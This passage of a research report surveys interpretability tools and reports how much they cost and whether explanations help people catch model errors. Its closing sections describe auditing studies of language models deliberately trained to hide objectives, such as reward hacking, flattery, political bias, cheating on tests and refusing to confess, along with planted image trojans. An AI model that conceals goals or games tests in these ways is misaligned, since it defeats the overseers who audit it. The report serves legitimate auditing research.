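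Storage was a problem too, because an autoencoder learns from a language model's saved activations. Saving the activations for eight billion tokens at one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took about 100 tebibytes, or nearly 14 kilobytes per token, and the whole project stored about 20 pebibytes. Still, Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as generating them once more.

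Google DeepMind (2025) reported storing about 110 petabytes of data for Gemma Scope 2, almost five times as much as for its predecessor, and training over a trillion parameters. The tools cover Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

Part of the growth came from tools that follow features across several layers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that one such tool, the cross-layer transcoder, connects every pair of layers, so the computing it needs would normally grow with the square of the number of layers. By skipping inactive features, they made the computing grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but the number of parameters still grows with the square. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

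Once a laboratory has trained these tools, anyone can use them on as many texts as they like. The published ones work only on the models they were made for, but developers can adapt them to related models. McDougall and colleagues, for example, adapted the autoencoders for the basic Gemma 3 models to the versions trained for conversation.

### The hours spent reading circuits

Circuit tracing uses such features to follow a language model's computation from the prompt to the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Anthropic's small commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They first trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to stand in for part of the network. For each prompt, software then drew an attribution graph of how the active features affected each other and the output, and removed the graph's less important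 parts.

A researcher had to do the rest. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", she would read texts that activate each feature, group related features, and label the groups "Dallas", "Texas" or "say Austin". She would then test this explanation by changing the features in the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model output "Sacramento".

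Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimated that understanding a circuit took "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues reported gaining satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If each attempt took three hours, each satisfying explanation would take about twelve hours, although researchers probably abandon many failed attempts sooner. Even the successful graphs captured only a small part of the model's computation.

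Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for producing the graphs on open models, so other researchers could soon try the method. Researchers still had to read the graphs, and two projects in 2026 tried to automate that step.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, to group and label features. This cost about five cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585. They estimate that a full annotation by hand can take one to two hours. Their software found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas.

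They also compared their automatic groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs. A language model read each group's description and tried to pick the feature that belonged to it from ten candidates. It succeeded 67% of the time with the human-made groups and 81% with automatic groups of similar size. This test measures whether a group has a clear common theme, but doesn't measure whether the graph explains the answer correctly. On arithmetic, where researchers already know some of the internal structure, the automatic labels were too coarse to show it.

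Arora and colleagues automated more of the process. Their software groups neurons by which input tokens they respond to and which outputs they promote. One language model then describes each group, and another uses the description to predict the group's behaviour. On the questions about state capitals, the software's descriptions predicted which input tokens mattered about as well as human-written ones, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78 respectively. The software's descriptions were better at predicting effects on the output, with an average correlation of 0.81 against 0.65. A person still has to choose the number of groups.

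Cheap labels also let researchers look for unexpected behaviour. Patel and colleagues labelled graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, which at five cents each would cost about $50. Another language model picked out ten for people to review, and two were interesting. In one, features related to rivers were active before the model wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", although the text had mentioned only a highway. This suggests that the model had planned ahead. All of these graphs came from Gemma-2-2B, which is far smaller than the models laboratories most want to understand.

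### What limits a lender, and what limits a laboratory

A lender that refuses 1,000 applicants a day could explain every refusal, using 210,800 evaluations each, in about 35 minutes on the computer from the earlier example, well within the legal deadlines of about a month. With tree models or a trained explainer, the lender would need even less computing. Computing becomes a real expense if the lender uses a language model. A machine that does ten runs a second would take about 112 hours to do 4,048 runs for each of 1,000 applicants, so the lender would need five machines to keep up.

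For ordinary credit models, people's time is a tighter limit than computing time. Someone has to choose the reference cases, match the inputs to phrases that an applicant can understand, and check that the reasons are accurate. Most of this work recurs only when the model changes, but in Europe a person may also need to write or review each letter about an individual decision. If 50 applicants a day asked for a letter and each took 20 minutes, the work would occupy two employees full-time.

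A laboratory that studies a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, pays much more for computing. If the 15% reported for Gemma 2 9B held for such a model, a full set of autoencoders would cost about a seventh as much as training the model. The proportion may well be different at that scale, and a laboratory can spend less by studying only some layers, as Anthropic did with Claude 3 Sonnet. A rich company can buy more computing, but it has few people who can interpret a circuit. At three hours per prompt, one researcher could examine about 600 prompts in a working year and, at the 2025 success rate, understand about 150 of them.

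Labelling takes little work now that it is automated, at least on small models, but the graph still doesn't give a satisfying explanation for some prompts. Researchers also have to decide which automatic findings to believe and test them on the original model. Their judgment is probably the main limit for a large laboratory now.

University groups are more likely to run out of computing first. Lieberum and colleagues said they published their autoencoders partly because the computing needed to train a full set had limited research outside industry. Outsiders can use these autoencoders to study Gemma, but only the developer of a closed model has the activations needed to train autoencoders for it.

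## Do explanations improve the decisions of people who rely on a model?

Many models only give advice. The loan officer who sees the applicant's 50 points can still approve her, and the lender may hope that explaining the score will help the officer decide well. In most experiments, a model's advice makes people more accurate, but adding an explanation changes little. The exceptions suggest what a useful explanation has to do.

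### What a study has to measure

An officer who works with a model can make two kinds of mistake: overruling the model when it is right and following it when it is wrong. For yes-or-no decisions, the share that she gets right is

accuracy = a·f + (1 − a)·o,

where a is the share of cases that the model gets right, f is how often she follows it in those cases, and o is how often she overrules it in the others.

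Suppose the model is right about 80% of applicants, and an explanation makes the officer more willing to agree with it.

| | Score only | Score with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model when it is right (f) | 90% | 95% |
| Overrules the model when it is wrong (o) | 50% | 30% |
| Agrees with the model overall | 82% | 90% |
| Makes the right decision | 82% | 82% |

A survey would probably find that the officer trusts the model more, and the lender's records would show that she uses it more. But her decisions are no better, because she now misses more of the model's errors, which exactly cancels the benefit of agreeing with it more often in the easy cases.

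The officer improves on the model only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. When she sees only the score, she corrects 10 errors in every 100 cases and introduces 8. If the model were right 95% of the time and she overrode the same proportions of its right and wrong predictions, she would correct 2.5 errors and introduce 9.5, so the lender would get better decisions from the model alone.

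### An apartment model that people could read

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, varied how much of a model people could see while keeping its predictions almost the same. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The model used only two of them (floor area and number of bathrooms) for some people and all eight for others. Half of each group saw the model's coefficients, and the other half saw only its prediction.

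In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. Those who had a model guessed what it would predict for each apartment, saw the prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had unusually many bathrooms for one-bedroom apartments, two in one and three in the other. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its predictions for both were too high.

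People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions, so in that sense they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-input model with its coefficients hidden. Following the model more closely would have helped, because on average participants' adjustments made its predictions less accurate. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the coefficients corrected the model's error less than people who could not.

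The later experiments looked for the reason. The same thing happened when the researchers cut the prices to a tenth, closer to what most Americans pay, so unfamiliar New York prices were not to blame. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model. This allowed Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues to calculate the weight of advice,

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|,

where u₁ is the person's first estimate, m is the model's prediction and u₂ is the final estimate. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million gives the advice a weight of 0.5. This measure, too, showed no meaningful difference between the simplest visible model and the hidden eight-input one. However, people who saw the coefficients now corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments.

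In the fourth experiment, some people also saw a note pointing out that an apartment had an unusual layout. The note almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients. Reading the coefficients probably overloaded people with information, so they did not notice the odd number of bathrooms. A loan officer who studies the lender's formula might likewise overlook something strange in the applicant's file.

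### Explanations against a confidence score

By 2020 several studies had reported that explanations made people more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed eight of them and found that in each case the AI system alone would have done better than the people using it. In a study of loan defaults, for example, people who worked with an explained model closed only 68% of the gap between unaided people and the model. When a model is much better than its users, anything that persuades them to agree with it will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand it.

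Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. The workers earned a bonus for beating the AI, so they couldn't earn it by copying every answer.

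The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, such as 89%. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words chosen by LIME or an expert, and for the logic questions it was a short argument based on a test preparation book.

On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score were right 89% of the time, which was also better than the AI alone. Those who also saw the words that LIME ranked as most important to the AI's answer were right 88% of the time. In all three tasks, no type of explanation made people significantly more accurate than the recommendation and confidence score alone.

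The overall averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the loan officer's table. Experts' explanations did no better than LIME's on the reviews, so the tool can't be the only problem.

Bansal and colleagues also tried a more cautious explanation, which gave reasons for the two most likely answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then accepted these low-confidence recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly.

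### What people like and what helps them

Studies often replace the real decision with something easier to measure. Two common substitutes are asking people to predict what the AI will decide (a proxy task) and asking whether they like or trust its explanations. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether these substitutes lead to the same conclusions as the real task.

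Participants looked at photographs of meals. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted a simulated AI's answer to whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. In the real task, 102 others answered that question themselves, most of them with the AI's advice. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

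In the proxy task, 62% of people preferred the AI that showed similar meals. In the real task, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients, and they also trusted it more. Their decisions did not support that preference:

| Explanation | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Similar meals | 78% | 63% |
| List of ingredients | 81% | 48% |

The difference in the first column could easily be due to chance, but the difference in the second is statistically significant. A company that chose the ingredient list because users liked it would have picked the explanation that made the AI's errors harder to catch.

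Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort accounts for the reversal. To predict the AI's decision, people have to study its explanation, but someone judging a meal can glance at the explanation and accept the AI's answer. When 11 other people did the real task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention. A laboratory study that asks participants to comment on every explanation may therefore overestimate how carefully a busy loan officer would read one.

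This experiment also contains evidence in favour of explanations. People given both advice and an explanation were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those given only advice and 46% for those given neither. This does not necessarily contradict Bansal and colleagues, because their comparison group saw a confidence score as well as a recommendation, while this one saw only a recommendation. The comparison group here also had only 19 people, and the people given explanations still did no better than the AI alone.

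Other studies have found the same gap between opinions and results. In the beer experiment, 70% of the people who received experts' cautious explanations rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group was no more accurate. Buçinca and colleagues also cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when its explanations were misleading as when they were truthful.

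### Empty explanations in a chess lesson

If people like any explanation better than none, their approval isn't evidence that an explanation is good. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested this with chess puzzles. When a player made a mistake in practice, the software recommended the best move. One group received no explanation. A second received an empty one, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which only repeated that the software recommended the move. The third received a useful one, for example that the pawn's move would attack the king and a rook at once.

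The players then solved up to five test puzzles without help. Their score for each puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so two moves in 30 seconds earned 0.129 and two moves in 48 seconds earned 0.102.

| Explanation during practice | Average practice score | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

On the test, players who received useful explanations did significantly better than those who received empty ones (p = 0.024). The survey afterwards showed no significant difference between the groups in satisfaction or in how much they thought the software had explained, so the survey alone would not have revealed the benefit.

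The evidence is weaker than this contrast suggests. Players who got useful explanations did not do significantly better than those who got none. Empty explanations did not make people more satisfied than no explanations, although Shymanski and colleagues had expected them to. The test results come from the 70 players who remained after the researchers excluded unfinished attempts and those with too many mistakes. The survey had only about 30 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction. Shymanski and colleagues describe the research as still in progress. Their study also concerns learning from advice rather than deciding when to follow it, and people, not a model, wrote the explanations.

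### Who takes part in these studies, and what do they do?

State and colleagues also collected opinions when they questioned legal experts about credit explanations, as many studies do. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 evaluations with users and found that many relied on questionnaires about trust, satisfaction and how understandable the explanations seemed. Others gave people decisions to make and recorded their accuracy, time and errors. Twenty-nine of the evaluations tested experts in the subject, 33 tested general or non-expert users, and 17 included both technical and non-technical people.

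In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) found 82 studies that met their standards. They observe that most papers focus on understanding, trust and performance. However, of the 274 papers on healthcare applications that they checked in the last round, 84 had no evaluation with users, 39 did not evaluate the explanation, and 18 tested people without the relevant knowledge, such as laypeople judging breast cancer predictions.

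### What the pooled experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, because the result of a single experiment depends heavily on its task. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among participants. If loan officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 would mean a difference of about 5 points.

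Across the 370 results, people with AI outperformed people alone by an average g of 0.64. However, the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, with an average g of −0.23. AI advice usually improved people's performance, but in most of these settings someone who cared only about the measured outcome should have used the better of the two alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations from the AI nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference, and they suggest that researchers should pay less attention to both. That advice is stronger than the evidence behind it, because studies with explanations differ from studies without them in other ways, such as the task and the participants. The average effect could also be close to zero because some explanations helped and others did harm. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of an explanation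 depends on the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check.

It mattered much more who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
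|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who know birds well can probably tell when the AI has misidentified one, but people who can hardly recognise a fake review have little basis for deciding when to overrule it.

The same team published an update, *AutoAnalysis*, on 26 October 2026 (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It describes an automated system in which AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the results. The update covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. The main findings are similar. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, based on the 171 results that allowed this comparison).

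In the new analysis, people did gain more from the AI, compared with working alone, when the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). This is the best pooled evidence in favour of explanations so far, but the explanations might have either helped people recognise good advice or persuaded them to follow an AI that was better than they were. The second possibility fits what Bansal and colleagues noticed in the early studies, and the new analysis's finding that people gained most when the AI was the stronger partner. Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons, but they report an association for explanations only with gains over people alone.

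They call these comparisons exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons, so some of the differences may be due to chance. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. The older analysis is probably more relevant to a lender, because the new one excludes simple predictive models, and credit scores usually come from such models.

### Where explanations have helped

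*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports two preregistered experiments on visual inspection, one in manufacturing and one in medicine. The manufacturing experiment is the clearest success for explanations. Workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 assessments of whether products had defects. Some had help from a black-box AI, and others from an AI that also produced a heat map of the image. The median error rate was five times lower with the heat maps. Explanations also improved performance in the medical experiment.

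These people were doing the kind of work they normally do, which may be part of the reason. In the 2026 analysis, online crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did, but in the 2024 analysis there was no significant difference between types of participant. Expertise can't be the whole explanation, because the people who judged meals were crowd workers, and similar photographs still helped them catch the AI's mistakes.

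Whether an explanation helps may depend on whether it makes the model's answer easier to check. A heat map shows a factory worker where to look, so she can see for herself whether there is a scratch. In one meal puzzle, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, an error anyone could see by comparing the photographs. A chess player who reads that a pawn attacks two pieces can confirm it on the board.

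The experiments in which explanations failed mostly lack this feature. People can't work out what a particular apartment is worth from knowing that a model adds $350,000 per bathroom, whereas a note about the odd layout draws their attention to what the model got wrong. Highlighted words in a beer review show which words influenced the AI, but the reader still has to judge the whole review. The book reviews are a partial exception, because explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% in the cases the AI got wrong. Most people could already recognise those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people relied on the AI less after seeing a few obvious ones.

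This pattern is a hypothesis drawn from a handful of studies that differ in many other ways. It would explain why credit is a difficult case. No officer can tell from an application whether the person will repay, and reading the Shapley values for the woman's file teaches the officer nothing about whether the lender's penalties are right for this applicant.

But the officer can check the facts, and if the explanation leads her to compare the recorded income with the bank statements, she may find an error that, once corrected, reverses the refusal. An explanation for loan officers might therefore work better as a short list of facts to verify than as a chart of how much each input contributed.

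### What this means for human oversight

The EU AI Act relies on overseers who can interpret a system's output and decide to disregard it. The experiments give no reason to assume that explanations will enable them to do this. In some experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept a wrong answer, which is the automation bias that overseers are meant to guard against under the Act.

Explanations could also affect which law applies, because whether the SCHUFA judgment applies depends on how strongly the lender draws on the score. If an explanation raised the officer's agreement with the score from 82% to 90%, as in the table above, an applicant would have a stronger argument that the score had effectively decided her case.

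Human oversight may still be useful despite these results. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that where law or ethics rules out full automation, the right test is to compare people who have AI with people alone, and the combination does well on that test. They add that a person may be worth including if she prevents rare but very serious errors, even when average accuracy falls. An experiment that counts every mistake equally would not detect that benefit.

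Changing how people work with the model may help more than changing the explanation. People corrected the apartment model's errors better when they had made their own estimates first. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Green and Chen in which people advised by an algorithm also did best when they decided before seeing its advice. A lender could hide the score until the officer has recorded a provisional decision, and have the software flag unusual files. This would take more of the officer's time, and none of these experiments tested people working through a full day of loan applications.

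A lender can also measure whether its officers catch errors. It can't tell which refusals were wrong, because it never learns whether those applicants would have repaid. But it could plant errors in test files, for example by entering an income that contradicts the attached bank statements, and count how often officers notice them with and without an explanation. With 20 planted errors, a detection rate of 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so a fall to 30% could easily be chance. With 100 errors in each condition, the lender would probably detect a fall of that size.

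## Do interpretability tools help developers and auditors find faults?

Developers and auditors use explanations to judge the model itself, not a single applicant as a loan officer does. They can look at hundreds of cases before the lender refuses anyone, and they usually know more about machine learning than a loan officer. To test whether explanations help them, researchers often put a fault into a model or its training data and count how often people find it.

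### Data scientists and a spoiled dataset

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave eleven data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Six had a generalised additive model, the kind Caruana used for pneumonia, with a chart for each input. The other five had SHAP charts for a model made of many decision trees. The researchers had introduced faults into the census data that other data scientists had described from their own work. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, as data scientists often do when values are missing. The model's predictions then jumped at exactly 38.

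The participants answered questions about six issues and noticed 2.5 of them on average. Most of the successes came from two questions that people could answer with little help from the charts, such as whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work today, so the average overstates how useful the charts were. The other four issues were defects in the data, and the average participant noticed only one. Four people noticed the false ages, although any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

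Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable but rated it no less ready for use. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds thought the model was ready. People with the additive model read their charts more accurately than people with SHAP, though the two groups also saw different models.

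Kaur (2024) cites several later studies in which practitioners and laypeople misused such tools or trusted them too much. Making the tools easier to operate doesn't solve this problem. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) tested a program that lets people produce SHAP values and two other kinds of explanation without programming. At least 80% of the 20 users completed each task, and novices tended to trust the explanations more than experts did. But no task involved finding a fault, so the study can't show whether the novices' trust was justified.

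### Predicting what a model will do

A developer can't recognise odd behaviour unless she has some idea of how the model normally behaves. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations improve that understanding. Their 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and repeated their predictions. In another test, they predicted what the model would do after an input was edited. Hase and Bansal balanced cases the model got right with cases it got wrong, so students could not succeed by giving the true answer.

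With LIME, accuracy on census records rose by 11 percentage points (margin of error 9), from an average of 71%. On film reviews it rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance. Explanations that compared a case with a typical example raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points, from 63%. This gain and the one on census records were the only statistically significant gains among 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one such result.

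Again, the students' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them with edited inputs. A combination of four methods was among the best rated but did not clearly help. The LIME result is still relevant to credit because the census records, like loan applications, consist of a few named facts about a person.

### Heat maps that ignore the model

Developers who work with images often use heat maps, also called saliency maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on the model at all. They made a map for a trained network, then replaced the network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output, and made the map again after each replacement.

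A map that explains what a network learned should change when the network's weights change. For the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, the derivatives with respect to the inputs are w₁ and w₂, so a map of the derivatives changes whenever the weights do. A map that stays the same after someone has destroyed everything the network learned can't help anyone debug that learning.

Maps of plain derivatives passed this test, and so did Grad-CAM, which uses derivatives at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which also calculates derivatives but discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines in a picture without a trained model. Integrated gradients, which adds up derivatives along a path from a blank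 image to the real one, gave a mixed result. The signs of its values became scrambled almost immediately, but a person could still make out the photographed bird in the map after several layers had been randomized.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network on them. The network memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels and did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

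*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this. In a photograph of a single object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, so similar maps don't prove that the method is broken. The paper instead tests methods on pictures with two objects, only one of which determines the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. The result of a randomisation test therefore depends on the images. The 2018 experiments are still a good reason not to judge a method by how sensible its maps look.

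### False cues that nobody suspects

A heat map can depend on the model and still not help the person reading it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it could sort empty scenes with 97% accuracy. Most of the heat maps correctly highlighted the background. In a separate study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sold dog-breed classifiers. Most said that the maps for a model that had learned a false cue highlighted the wrong part of the picture, yet some still recommended selling it. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels much more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. The heat maps would have helped little there, because an image's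 map looked much the same whether its training label was right or wrong.

These testers could see the false cue in the pictures. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied a harder and more realistic case, in which the developer doesn't know what to look for. They added a hospital's tag to X-rays of children's hands from one age group, so that a network could recognise the group by the tag. In other versions the cue was a pattern of stripes or a slightly blurred background. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the cue to other images changed its answer to the cue's group more than 85% of the time.

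The heat maps highlighted the tag when an X-ray contained it, but they gave the developer no reliable sign that anything was wrong when she looked only at X-rays without it. The maps also tended to highlight the tag for networks that did not use it, which could lead a developer to repair a sound model. No heat map reliably revealed the blur, even in images that had it.

Adebayo and colleagues then showed dog-breed models to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Only some participants knew that the model might rely on a false cue. The table gives the median answer to whether participants would recommend a faulty model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

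| Explanation | Not warned about false cues | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more hesitant, but only those who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the model. TCAV users supply examples of a concept, such as hospital tags, and the software measures how much the model's output depends on that concept. They therefore have to suspect that the tags are a problem before they can test for them.

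*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all. It proposes another measure, which compares explanations from models with and without a false cue. A measurable difference would show that the explanations contain information about the cue, but a developer normally has only one model and has to notice the problem without this comparison.

### Planted triggers in image models

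Explaining a network's output on existing images can't reveal a fault that none of those images sets off. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, therefore tested methods that create new images designed to produce a particular output. They took a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and planted twelve trojans, which are faults that link a trigger to a wrong label. For example, a smiley-face sticker on any picture usually made the network label it "bullfrog", and a fork often led to the label "cicada". They planted the trojans by relabelling a small part of the training data, about one image in 3,000 for each sticker. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 2.9 points.

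The researchers first tested 16 heat-map methods, and made the task easy by supplying images that contained the trigger sticker. Most of the methods struggled to locate the sticker better than an edge detector did.

The nine methods that create images were tested without such help. For each method, 100 people looked at the images it had produced for a trojan and picked the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and people averaged no more than 50% with any single method. They did best when they saw the images from all nine methods, though the improvement could be due to chance. No method worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole picture, such as giving it the texture of elephant skin. A developer would find the task harder because she would not have a list of eight possible triggers.

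### Hidden behaviour in language models

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing exercise on a language model that they had trained to pursue and conceal an objective. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training measure without doing what the developers wanted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Taylor and colleagues ran another exercise, in which teams that could only question the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed. These exercises show that people can sometimes uncover a concealed objective, but they involve too few teams to compare many tools, and the same people cannot repeat an exercise once they know the answer.

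Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as needed. They trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or cheating on programming tests. They instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models.

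The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it had one more tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

| What the agent could use | Success over all 56 models |
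|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue a raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Letting the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of automated test conversations (Petri) | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

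The three best tools don't look inside the model. Tools that read or change its internal activity raised the agent's success rate with some models and lowered it with others. For models trained on documents and then given the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained on conversations, they made almost no difference. After the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 points. In the hardest group, which combined conversations with the stronger training, nine of the twelve tools lowered the agent's success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points.

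Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped with one model. That model criticised proposals to regulate AI, and the agent discovered this in 8 of 16 attempts with a sparse autoencoder, compared with 1 of 16 by chatting. The active features concerned regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about those subjects. Two of the tools that use a helper succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on the same model. Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools on 12 models, including this one, so all these figures may somewhat overstate the tools' performance.

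### Why a good tool may not help its user

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate clues when tested alone but did not help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could make the model continue a raw text, it never did so. A helper model improved the results, largely by trying many different prompts that the agent didn't have to come up with itself.

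Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent followed up these false leads. When the agent had records of test conversations, it questioned the model about a third as often as without them, and missed behaviours it would otherwise have found.

The agent also failed to turn clues into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a clue. But the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for cheating.

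The data scientists in the census study made a similar mistake when they explained away the jump they saw at age 38. However, an AI agent is not a human auditor. A more capable agent might also use the same tools better, so Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow.

### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

Some audits look for something specific, such as whether a model's internal activity reveals that a user has a harmful purpose. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe, which calculates

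p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the activation and p is the estimated probability that the request is harmful. A training algorithm chooses the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples. A developer can also train a probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of on h. Researchers hoped that such a probe would rely on meaningful concepts and therefore work better on unfamiliar requests.

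Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 and found that sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes, which also take little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority "for the moment". The company kept working on them and released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

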